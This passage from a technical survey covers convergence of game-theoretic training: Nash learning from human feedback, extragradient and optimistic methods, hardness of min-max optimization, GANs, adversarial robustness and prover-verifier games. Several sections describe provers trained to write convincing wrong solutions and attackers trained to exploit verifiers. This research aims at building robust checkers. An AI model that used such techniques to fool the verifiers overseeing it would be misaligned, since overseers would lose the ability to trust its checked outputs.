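⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ (τ − ½‖A + B‖)·‖z − w‖².

Equality holds when u and v have the same length and point in the directions that A + B stretches most, so the game is strongly monotone exactly when τ exceeds half the spectral norm of A + B. In a zero-sum game B = −A, so any positive τ is enough. If the strategies are probability vectors, the entries of u and the entries of v each sum to zero, so only the effect of A + B on such vectors matters.

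A cooperative version of the checking game shows the failure. A helpful prover writes each solution in one of two notations, the verifier prepares to read one of them, and both receive 1/2 + 2xy, the probability that the notations match. Here A = B = 2, so strong monotonicity requires τ above 2. With τ = 1 and fair coins as references, each player's objective is strongly concave, but the game has three equilibria, whereas a strongly monotone game can have only one. The three are: both use the first notation, both use the second, or both toss coins. If both players slightly favour the same notation, each gradient step strengthens that preference until they always use it.

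*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) relies on the faulty step. The paper trains a generator of reasoning errors against a model that detects them, and the two players' rewards do not sum to zero.

Players can still converge when the condition fails. Suppose the prover's payoff is −2xy and the verifier's is 6xy. Then A + B = 4, and the condition again requires τ > 2, but with small enough steps the players converge for any positive τ. Multiplying the verifier's payoff by one third would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's best reply.

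Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* that optimistic methods come within ε of an equilibrium in order 1/ε² steps whenever the sum of the players' regrets cannot be negative. This condition covers games equivalent to zero-sum ones. They also explain why no similar result can hold for all games. If every player has low regret and the strategies converge, they converge to an equilibrium, and computing an equilibrium of a general game is believed to be intractable.

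### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences by first fitting a reward model, which gives each response a single score. These scores cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three equally common groups of people. Response 2 beats response 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each two-thirds of the time. If one group is slightly rarer than the others, training on scores produces a model that always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the population can change which response it gives.

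Munos and colleagues instead set up a game between two policies, where a policy is a language model that assigns a probability to every response to a prompt. A policy's payoff is how often people prefer its responses to its opponent's. The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. The rules are the same for both players, so one model can play against itself. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example, it gives the three responses almost equal probability, which a single language model can do because it samples its responses.

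Each player also pays τ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. This bias is partly deliberate, since a learned preference model may be unreliable on responses far from those the reference produces. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the current policy π play against a blend proportional to π^(1 − ητ)·μ^(ητ) and then updates from that blend. With exact updates and a separate probability for every response, they proved that after T steps

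KL(π*, π(T)) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)),

where π* is the penalised equilibrium. The experiments used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, for which the bound is 12.5. That is too large to imply anything about how often the two policies would give different responses. To guarantee that their probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most 0.1, the bound would need about 6 million steps.

The experiments used a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD to train a small model to summarise online posts, and a larger language model judged the summaries. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained on a reward score, and none of the 13 other models in the study beat it more than half the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches rely on different learned models of preference, and that they did not aim to show that either is better. They also did not train any of the 13 models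 specifically to beat the best version, so the comparisons do not measure its duality gap.

In two runs from the same study, the opponent was an exponential average of the policy's own past weights. The averaged model won 48% of comparisons against the last iterate in one run and 65.9% in the other, which had the longer averaging window. The margin of error was about 2 points, so the 48% result is roughly a tie.

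### Moving references and extragradient steps for language models

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied the moving reference to this game. At fixed intervals, the current policy replaces both the reference and the opponent. If the players solve each penalised game exactly, each update brings the reference strictly closer, in KL divergence, to the nearest equilibrium of the original game. The theorem gives no convergence rate for these updates.

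Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using prompts about safety. The average harmfulness score, assigned by another model, fell from 6.4 before training to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after the three rounds. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's in 52%, 70% and 80% of cases. A run with a fixed reference did worse, which they take as confirmation of the theory. But a fixed reference also keeps the model close to its starting point, so the other model may be less harmful only because it moved further from that point, not because it is nearer to an equilibrium.

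Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, kept the reference fixed and replaced the plain step with an extragradient one. With exact updates, the policy converges exponentially fast to the penalised equilibrium. If the reference is also uniform and the penalty weak enough, the policy's gap in the original game falls below ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, ignoring logarithms. But the theorem requires a step size below 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 possible responses, the step size must already be below 0.0005, and a language model has far more than 1,000.

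Noise in the preference estimates adds the term 4σ² log(3n)/τ to the bound on the KL divergence, where σ² measures the noise. Smaller steps do not reduce this term, as in the noisy version of the game xy. A weaker penalty increases it, so a developer with noisy data cannot remove the bias simply by lowering τ.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) use two reference policies, the fixed starting model and one that follows the policy during training. They first analysed plain self-play with only the fixed reference, and could prove convergence only when the penalty was strong enough. They do not know whether this requirement is real or comes from the proof. Adding the second reference removes the requirement, because the extra penalty steadies each stage of training and vanishes as the policy and the second reference come together.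 The method still converges to the equilibrium of the game penalised toward the fixed reference, so the bias from that penalty remains.

In the practical version, Nash Prox, the second reference is an exponential average of the policy's weights. This average only steadies training and need not be a good model itself. On a synthetic preference game, Nash Prox came closer to the penalised equilibrium than every other method compared, including EGPO, whose distance from equilibrium rose and fell during training. On Gemma-3-4B, a larger judge preferred Nash Prox's responses to those of plain self-play 56.3% of the time, with a margin of 1.7 points.

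Two other papers address how much of this extra machinery is necessary. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a mirror descent rule, but suggests that exponential convergence for general preferences needs a second penalty for moving away from the current policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves exponential convergence without any penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition is demanding for language models because many possible responses are nonsense that loses to any sensible answer.

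### Which checkpoints the experiments compared

All these methods promise a good last iterate, but their experiments do not always test one.

| Method | Reference | Equilibrium in the theory | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | fixed | penalised | after 10,000 steps |
| Magnetic preference optimization (Wang and colleagues) | moves each round | original | every round, including the last |
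| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | fixed | penalised, or near the original with a weak penalty | best two of ten checkpoints |
| Nash Prox (Tiapkin and colleagues) | one fixed, one trailing | penalised | main text does not specify |

Zhou and colleagues trained six methods for ten epochs, or passes through the prompts, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They then compared only the two checkpoints from each method with the highest win rates against the reference model. EGPO's best two were from epochs 5 and 8, and only Nash-MD's best two included its final checkpoint. EGPO won 53–56% of comparisons with Nash-MD and 51–53% with magnetic preference optimization. Because these results concern selected checkpoints, they provide little evidence about the last iterate. They also aren't evidence about the best iterate in Cai and colleagues' sense, because the checkpoint with the highest win rate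 against one fixed opponent may not have the smallest duality gap.

The same experiment contains such a reversal. The selected checkpoints of magnetic preference optimization had win rates of 70% and 72% against the reference model, lower than the 73% of the Nash-MD checkpoints. Yet they beat the Nash-MD checkpoints in every direct comparison, with win rates of 51% to 54%.

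## What survives when the players are neural networks

Most guarantees in the previous sections require a convex-concave objective, and objectives with neural network players are not convex-concave. Without that property, extragradient and optimistic steps can cycle forever or stop at a pair that is a bad choice for one of the players. In the worst case, no gradient-based training rule finds even an approximate resting point in a feasible number of steps. Some guarantees still hold for narrower classes of games, mostly for the best iterate or a randomly chosen one.

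### Resting points that are not solutions

An earlier example shows that convexity fails. It took two equally good copies of the A-blind verifier that differed only in the order of their hidden units, and averaging their weights produced a much worse network. If the objective were concave in the verifier's weights, the average would do at least as well as the copies. Reordering hidden units produces such pairs in almost any network.

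Gidel and colleagues point out that a pure equilibrium may not exist when the losses are non-convex. They therefore look for stationary points, as do most researchers working on non-convex problems. At a stationary point, neither player can improve to first order by a small permitted move.

A stationary point can be far from a solution. Suppose the prover places a flaw at a position x on a line from −1 to 1, and the verifier concentrates its search at y. The verifier's score is

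f(x, y) = −(x − y)²,

so it does best by looking exactly where the flaw is. No pair (x, y) is an equilibrium. If x = y the prover wants to move the flaw, and otherwise the verifier wants to move its search. The duality gap is (1 + |y|)², which is never below 1. Yet both gradients are zero whenever x = y, although the prover is then making its worst possible choice.

Gradient descent-ascent leads to such a pair. The prover moves away from the verifier exactly as fast as the verifier follows. From x = 0.2 and y = 0, with a step size of 0.05, both move right by 0.02 per step until the flaw reaches the end of the line at step 40. The verifier then closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, and training converges to x = y = 1. This moves the verifier from 0, the safest place to look, to one of the two worst. Both players' gradients vanish there, but the duality gap is 4, the largest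 possible in this game.

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which the prover places the flaw at −1 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier looks at 0.

### Convergence of strategies and of weights

A game can be convex-concave in the players' strategies but not in the network weights that produce them. In the checking game, for example, the verifier could be a network with one weight v that looks for flaw A with probability q = σ(v). The fooled rate is then linear in q but S-shaped in v. The gradient for v also contains the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at v = 0, where the verifier is unbiased, and about 0.0025 at v = 6, where it looks for A 99.75% of the time. Against the same prover, the biased verifier learns about a hundred times more slowly than the unbiased one, so a small gradient does not show that the verifier is close to equilibrium.

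Weights can also keep changing after the strategy has converged. In the two-verifier example, doubling a hidden unit's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A developer who wants a reliable verifier needs its acceptance probabilities to converge, whether or not its weights do.

The theorems on learning from human preferences apply to strategies in which the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. A gradient step on a language model's weights changes the probabilities of many responses at once, so the proofs do not cover the networks in the experiments.

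### A cycle that traps extragradient

A small change to the game xy is enough to defeat the methods that solve it. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is a small positive number and neither player has limits. The only stationary point is x = y = 0. With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from it changes at the rate 2εy²(1 − y²). Close to the origin this is positive, so the players spiral outward, and far away the y⁴ term pulls them back. Over a circle of radius r, the mean of y² is r²/2 and the mean of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The two effects balance at r² = 4/3, so the players settle into a cycle with a radius of about 1.15 that contains no stationary point.

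Hsieh and colleagues proved that plain, implicit, extragradient and optimistic steps can all end up on such a cycle. Their theorem allows noisy gradients and assumes step sizes that shrink towards zero. If the steps are small enough and the players start near the cycle, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. The result also holds when the players alternate updates, or when one player updates several times for each update of the other.

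The shrinking steps matter because extragradient's pull towards the centre weakens with them. With a fixed step size h, each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by about

1 − h² + hε(1 − 3r²/4).

The players still cycle if the step size h is below ε, at a radius r given by r² = (4/3)(1 − h/ε), and spiral into the origin if h is above ε. For ε = 0.01, a step size of 0.005 leaves them on a cycle of radius 0.82, while a step size of 0.1 takes them to the origin. With plain simultaneous steps of size 0.005, they settle on a wider cycle of radius about 1.41.

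In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2023) raise an objection related to this dependence on step size. In the limit of infinitely small steps, plain, extragradient and optimistic updates all follow the same equation, so an analysis based on that limit cannot explain why they behave differently in practice. The paper derives equations that keep the terms proportional to the step size, and uses them to prove that the optimistic method's last iterate converges in monotone games. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the game with the cycle is not monotone.

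Reaching the origin does not solve this game. When x = 0, the maximiser's payoff is ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), which has a local minimum at y = 0, so the maximiser gains by moving slightly in either direction. The game has no pure equilibrium, because the minimiser can lower f without limit whenever y is nonzero. It has a mixed equilibrium in which the minimiser plays x = 0 and the maximiser plays y = 1 or y = −1 with equal probability.

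By symmetry, the average of the positions on the cycle is also the origin, where the duality gap is ε/4. If each player instead draws its position at random from the cycle, the resulting mixture has a gap of about ε/12. Almost every individual pair of positions on the cycle has an infinite gap. The mixture therefore has the smallest gap of the three, but more training does not shrink it.

In a second example, Hsieh and colleagues built a game with a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), surrounded by an unstable cycle that repels players approaching from outside. Most noisy runs therefore never find the solution. The researchers also observed that the averaged iterates can converge to a point where the gradients are not zero, and that Adam and similar adaptive methods fail on both games. They left open whether such cycles occur in large GANs, and did not suggest that these cycles are the main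 cause of failed GAN training.

### How hard stationary points are to find

Complexity results rule out a training rule that works efficiently on every smooth objective, though a better rule might avoid these traps on some. Non-convexity is less of an obstacle with a single player, because gradient descent finds a point where no first-order improvement exceeds ε within order 1/ε² gradient evaluations.

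Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that the two-player version is much harder. They studied approximate local solutions, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Over bounded sets, with the tolerances suitably matched, such solutions always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with a known start must end, though the path may be exponentially long. Computing an equilibrium of a general game, which is presumably intractable, is also PPAD-complete.

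The 2020 hardness proof relied on joint constraints, under which one player's move can change what the other is allowed to do. GANs and verifiers do not have such constraints. The proof even applied to objectives that are concave for the maximiser, which are tractable when each player has separate constraints. It therefore left open whether the usual training problem is hard.

Four papers from 2026 address that problem. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. Earlier hardness proofs for general games rely on one player imitating the other. This is impossible in a zero-sum game because the imitated player gains by moving away. The new proof instead uses pairs of variables to represent the signals in a logical circuit. At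 any stationary point, either all the signals are consistent, which solves one hard problem, or the two values in some pair are nearly equal, which solves another.

This result assumes that PPAD problems are hard. A few months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for any method that learns about the objective only by measuring its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of measurements such a method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the required accuracy tightens only polynomially. The bound applies to every update rule described so far, even with unlimited computation between steps.

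Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness even for quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms. As in the checking game, the objective is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, but each player controls many variables, and some terms multiply two variables of the same player.

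The fourth paper, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026), concerns two-dimensional problems. A grid search solves these in about 1/ε² measurements, so they can be hard only at very high accuracy. CLS is a smaller class than PPAD. A CLS-hard problem has no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of correct digits, unless every problem in CLS is easy.

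These are worst-case results for objectives built to be hard, and the objectives that developers train networks on may be easier. But any convergence theorem for neural networks will have to assume more about the game than smoothness.

### Conditions under which the methods still work

One such assumption, the Minty condition, is that some pair z* satisfies

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every permitted z,

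so that a small step against the joint gradient never increases the distance from z*. Monotonicity requires a similar inequality for every two pairs, while this one involves only z*. The earlier proof that extragradient approaches an equilibrium used monotonicity only to obtain this inequality, so it carries over unchanged. The distance to z* still falls at every step, and the bound on the best iterate's gradient still holds.

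*Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar guarantee for a method that uses one gradient per step. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, or 1/ε⁴ gradients if they are noisy. The guarantee applies to the best iterate, which the method identifies as the one around which its variables move least. A developer can record this movement during training, whereas measuring the duality gap would require training new opponents. If the left side of the condition is at least σ‖z − z*‖² for some positive σ, the last iterate also converges exponentially fast.

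The result is again only a stationary point. Song and colleagues give the example f = x²y², which satisfies the condition with z* at the origin. Both gradients are zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0. But at x = 1 and y = 0, the maximiser would gain by changing y in either direction.

A weaker version of the condition lets the left side fall as low as −ρ‖F(z)‖² for a small ρ. This adds a term of 2ηρ‖F(z̃)‖² to the extragradient proof, where z̃ is the trial pair. The pull of η²‖F(z)‖² outweighs this term only if the step size η is more than about 2ρ, so steps can be too short as well as too long. The game with the cycle satisfies the weak condition at the origin with ρ = ε. This fits the calculation above, where extragradient escaped the cycle once h exceeded ε.

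The condition explains why extragradient can succeed on some non-convex games. A developer cannot check it before training a neural network, because nobody knows z* yet and the inequality would have to hold at every setting of the weights.

Guarantees also exist when only one player's problem is non-convex. Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, assume that f is concave in y but place no such condition on x. They judge the minimiser by

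Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

its loss against the best reply. Extragradient and optimistic steps reach a nearly stationary point of a smoothed version of Φ after order 1/ε⁶ gradients, or 1/ε⁸ with noise. If f is strongly concave in y, order κ²/ε² gradients are enough without noise, where κ measures how unevenly f curves. Plain gradient descent-ascent has the same rates in ε. Mahdavinia and colleagues also proved that, without noise, their own bounds are tight for the step sizes they use, so the advantage that extragradient has in bilinear games disappears here. For objectives that are only concave in y, the bound covers the mean over all steps, which makes it a guarantee for the random iterate.

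To apply this result to a verifier, we would make the verifier x. The prover's problem would then have to be concave in the prover's weights, which is not true of a neural network. The line game is the other way around, since the verifier's problem is concave and the prover's is non-convex. In that game Φ is zero wherever the prover places the flaw, so the guarantee holds trivially and implies nothing about the verifier.

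### Optimistic and extragradient GANs

The first experiments with these methods on neural networks date from 2017 and 2018. Daskalakis and colleagues generated 40,000 six-letter DNA sequences from a known distribution and trained Wasserstein GANs to reproduce it. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure the KL divergence between the generator's output and it. They trained 50 models for every combination of method and learning rate and compared the median results under two rules for choosing a checkpoint.

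When they chose the checkpoint with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data, three versions of the optimistic method took the top three places among 13 methods. When they used the last epoch, an optimistic version of Adam came first. The second comparison does test final checkpoints, but its winner was fragile. With a learning rate ten times higher, the same method came last of all 39 combinations, and it had ranked only eleventh under the first rule.

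The comparison also changed both the optimizer and the update ratio. The winning optimistic runs updated the discriminator once per generator step, while every baseline updated it five times. Among methods that used five updates, Adagrad, a standard adaptive method, did best under the first rule, and optimistic and ordinary methods were mixed in the ranking behind it. The advantage may come from optimism, the update ratio, or the combination of the two, which could matter because the optimistic forecast works best when the opponent takes few steps.

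Their experiment on CIFAR-10 images did include a baseline with one discriminator update. Ordinary Adam performed poorly with one update and better with five, but optimistic Adam with one update had a higher inception score than either. They repeated the comparison between the two best settings 35 times over 30 epochs.

Gidel and colleagues combined Adam with extragradient steps and with one-gradient variants, and trained two kinds of GAN on the same images. The table gives the inception scores without iterate averaging. For each score, they took the best value reached during each run, then the mean over five runs.

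| Method | Small convolutional network, clipped weights | Residual network, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 6.05 | 7.51 |
| Adam, five discriminator updates | 5.45 | 7.57 |
| Extragradient Adam | 6.38 | 7.90 |
| Adam with extrapolation from the past | 5.98 | 7.84 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 |

Extragradient Adam beat both baselines on both networks, though it computes two gradients per update. The one-gradient methods helped only on the residual network. On the small network, they scored slightly below simultaneous Adam. With uniform weight averaging added, extragradient Adam reached 8.47 on the residual network, compared with a previous best of 8.2. Gidel and colleagues did not prove convergence for their Adam variants, which rescale each gradient by its recent size.

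As in the averaging experiments, a better inception score does not show that training has converged, because the score measures only the generator's images. Reporting the best score of a run makes the problem worse. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose the discriminator's weights start at zero and the steps are very small, so that the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Twice per cycle, the generator's mean is exactly right while the discriminator is furthest from its equilibrium. The best generator of the run would have a perfect score, although the players never get closer to equilibrium.

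To find evidence of convergence, a developer would need to measure both players over time. They could track whether the players' outputs on a fixed set of examples stop changing, then freeze each player and train new opponents against it. If several new opponents, trained from different starting points, do almost no better than the original opponent, the pair is probably close to equilibrium.

### Earlier and later checkpoints of robust classifiers

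Adversarially trained classifiers provide evidence about the player that most resembles a verifier. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that when a linear classifier and an attacker take turns playing their best responses, the classifier may never converge, even though the game has a unique pure equilibrium in which the classifier is robust.

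This can happen with a single weak feature. Suppose its average value is 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier treats high values as a sign of the first class, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2. A classifier trained on these altered data learns the reverse rule. The attacker then shifts the averages to 0.4 and −0.4, and the classifier returns to its original rule. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts both averages to zero, and the classifier ignores the feature.

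Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found a different problem with late checkpoints in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The error on attacked test images reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose for much of the remaining training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. The final classifier was therefore less robust to attacks on new images than an earlier checkpoint, and using that checkpoint instead improved robustness about as much as several more elaborate training methods did.

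Falling training error alongside rising test error is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples. If the classifier were cycling instead, it would be adapting to an attack that keeps changing, so its error under fresh attacks would rise and fall on the training images too. More varied data can reduce overfitting, but it would not stop the weak feature's rule from reversing, since that happens even when both players know the data distribution exactly.

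A developer can tell the causes apart by running a new attack on every saved checkpoint, using both training and held-out examples. If later checkpoints do worse only on held-out examples, overfitting is the likelier cause. If robustness on the training examples also rises and falls repeatedly, the players may be cycling. Overfitting and cycling can happen in the same run.

Standard adversarial training offers some protection against cycling because it computes new alterations for every batch, so the classifier takes only one step before the attack is updated. If the attack is close to the strongest possible, the classifier is in effect minimising its worst-case error, an ordinary one-player problem. In the alternating game, by contrast, the classifier trains fully against fixed alterations. A neural-network prover also responds more slowly than a freshly computed attack, because it must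 change its weights to exploit a new weakness in the verifier.

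## The verifier from the final training round

A developer who saves the verifier at the end of training gets a single point on the players' path, and in the checking game it matters a great deal which point. Suppose the steps are small and the players circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.4. The verifier's worst-case fooled rate is 1/2 + |y|, so it rises from 50% to 90% and falls back twice a lap. The mean of |sin θ| over a circle is 2/π, so a checkpoint drawn at random has an average rate of

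1/2 + 0.4 × 2/π ≈ 0.755.

The verifier's rate is above 85% for about a third of the lap and below 55% for only 8% of it. The averaged strategy has y = 0 and a rate of 50%.

The alternating run with h = 0.1 that starts from x = 0.4 and y = 0 follows this circle closely. If it stops at step 1,000, the final verifier has a worst-case rate of 69%. The rate is 50.4% at step 1,005 and 90% at step 1,020.

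| Prover x | Verifier y | Fooled rate in training | Duality gap | Worst-case fooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 34% | 0.57 | 78% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.40 | 90% |
| −0.28 | 0.28 | 66% | 0.57 | 78% |

The best and worst verifiers on the circle have the same fooled rate in training and the same duality gap. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest fooled rate in training gives a verifier that the right prover fools 78% of the time. Picking one where the verifier has stopped changing is even worse, because the verifier's gradient, 2x, is zero when the verifier is furthest from a fair coin and largest when it is a fair coin.

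The first row also shows that the verifier can be robust even when the pair has not converged. The prover plants flaw A 90% of the time, so the pair is not in equilibrium. But a developer who discards the prover at that point has the best verifier this game allows, and another training step would make the verifier worse.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, set a stricter standard. They distinguish a verifier's average loss over problems from its loss on the worst problem, and their definition of soundness limits the verifier's error on every false claim and against every prover. The worst-case fooled rate takes the worst prover but still averages over problems, so it can be low even if the verifier always fails on a few of them. They also prove that if validity tolerates some error, reaching a verifier-leading equilibrium can be neither necessary nor sufficient for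 a valid protocol. In that case, even a proof of convergence would not settle whether the verifier is sound.

### Retraining on a mixture of past provers

Developers who train language models this way usually work in rounds, and in each round they fit a verifier to solutions collected from the provers of earlier rounds. In the checking game, a verifier at y catches a prover at x with probability 1/2 + 2xy, so its mean catch rate against a set of past provers is 1/2 + 2x̄y, where x̄ is the mean of their strategies. A verifier fitted to the mixture is therefore a best reply to the average prover, which means it looks only for A if x̄ is positive and only for B if x̄ is negative.

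Suppose the initial prover plants flaw A 60% of the time, so x = 0.1. The first verifier looks only for A, so the next prover always plants B. The mean of x is now −0.2, so the second verifier looks only for B, and the prover after that always plants A. This brings the mean to 0.03, and the third verifier looks only for A again. After 100 provers the mean is −0.004, which is close to an even split between A and B. But the verifier fitted to all 100 still looks only for B, so a prover that plants A always fools it.

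Averaging has worked, but only on the prover's side. The verifiers from all the rounds also average out to nearly a fair coin, so a developer who kept all of them could use the mixture of models described earlier. A developer who keeps only the newest verifier doesn't get the mixture's guarantee. If the verifier trained last, this problem won't show up in the fooled rate recorded in training, because the latest prover plants B and this verifier catches it every time. After the prover takes its turn, the recorded rate for the same verifier is 100%.

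Adding a penalty to the verifier's objective can make the final verifier converge. If the verifier maximises 2x̄y − (τ/2)y², its best reply is y = 2x̄/τ, clipped to the allowed range, so it no longer jumps from one extreme to the other. With τ = 1 and the same sequence of provers, the verifier fitted to 100 of them is at y = −0.008, and its worst-case rate is 50.8%. The final verifier converges because its strategy varies continuously with the average prover, which converges. The average prover's updates follow the conditional gradient method (Frank–Wolfe), whose standard convergence proof needs the same smoothness. A neural network retrained from scratch may not respond as smoothly, because a small change in its data can lead it to rely on a different feature.

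The cycle in this example also depends on the verifier having time for only one check. A verifier that could check for both flaws would learn from the mixture to reject both, and later provers would need to find a new flaw. Replaying old provers would then teach the verifier to reject a growing set of flaws, and it could improve from round to round without averaging.

Anil and colleagues analyse a game in which the prover sees a bit and always argues that it is 1, but cannot send the message "1" when the bit is 0. A single verifier that accepts only that message is never fooled, so the equilibrium does not need randomness. They prove that plain gradient descent reaches this solution, apart from a small error due to an entropy penalty on the verifier, so the final verifier is as good as the average one.

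### A new verifier in every round

Kirchner and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with this kind of retraining in 2024, on grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. Every round initialised a new verifier and a new prover from the same models as before, and only the verifier's training data changed. These data were solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Each earlier round contributed equally, and each prover supplied equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The number of solutions per problem stayed fixed, so each earlier prover's share shrank as training went on.

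In the main run, the prover trained second in each round, and its turn ended when its incorrect solutions in the sneaky role scored as high as its correct solutions in the helpful role. Each round therefore ended with a known prover that could fool the current verifier by that measure. The verifier could still improve over the rounds in how much training a prover needed to reach that point.

This number of steps rose, but the sneaky and helpful provers were one model with two prompts, so their shared weights might have caused the rise. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds, using three rewards. Under two of the rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and its incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward was based only on the verifier's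 score, and an attack using it counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit.

| Computation used to pretrain the verifier, relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks still found exploits until round 4 |
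| 1/100 | No attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover similar to its verifier can easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They do not rule out that better training settings would have helped the smallest and largest verifiers.

The number of steps to an exploit measures how much work an attacker has to do, which is related to the worst-case fooled rate but not the same. In the checking game, a verifier that takes longer to exploit also has a lower worst-case fooled rate. Against a fixed verifier, the prover's gradient is 2y, so with a step size of 0.05, a prover that starts from a fair coin takes 13 steps to reach its best reply when y = 0.4 and 125 when y = 0.04. For language models, a long search might instead mean that the flaw is hard to find but works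 every time once found. A search limited to 8,000 steps cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The steady improvement in the 1/1,000 verifier's robustness is also partly due to tuning. Kirchner and colleagues chose the data mixture proportions for that size based on whether robustness rose over the rounds, then used the same proportions for the other sizes. The results for the 1/100 verifier are therefore better evidence that later verifiers are more robust.

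Another measurement used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem from the helpful prover and tested whether the verifier gave the highest score to a correct one. Verifiers from later rounds did so more often, but each verifier scored solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so the improvement may come partly from solutions that were easier to judge.

With one version of the prover's reward, the verifier did not become steadily more robust. The standard version gave a fixed penalty to any solution that the verifier scored below average, correct or not, so the prover had to be convincing first. The alternative gave the penalty only when the solution's correctness did not match the prover's role, and otherwise the reward was the verifier's score. With this alternative, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round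 5. By this measure, a developer who stopped after round 3 would have had a less robust verifier than one who stopped after round 1.

This pattern resembles the cycling in the checking game, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect a different cause. If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the mathematics. A later prover can then defeat it by imitating the helpful style. The researchers trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It could do so easily throughout training under the alternative reward, but did no better than chance by the last round under the standard reward.

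Robustness to one attack did not always carry over to others either. In a further experiment, the prover had no assigned role and just maximised the verifier's score. Over the rounds, the verifiers generally became more robust to this attack, but their robustness to the other two rose only in some cases.

### Optimistic updates for a process reward model

Juneja and colleagues used one of the convergent update rules from earlier sections to train a verifier. Their verifier is a process reward model, which judges single steps of a solution instead of the whole. A generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematics dataset to introduce an error, and the reward model has to detect the error. Both are language models with 8 billion parameters. An automatic check compares the new step with the original to decide whether it is actually wrong.

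| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

Half of the reward model's training data are correct steps from the dataset, and half are wrong steps from current and past generators. The reward model and the generator train in turns, each getting five gradient updates while the other stays fixed. Both use a standard reinforcement learning method with optimistic updates. Each model's objective also includes a small penalty for moving away from its starting model and a small entropy bonus for keeping its choices random.

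Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide other language models, called solvers, through problems. The reward model scored up to five candidates from the solver at each step. Across five mathematics benchmarks and four solvers, they report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier reward model, although the unweighted mean of the individual scores gives a gain of 2.3 points. They then removed parts of the method and measured one solver's accuracy on three benchmarks.

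| Version | Overall solver accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
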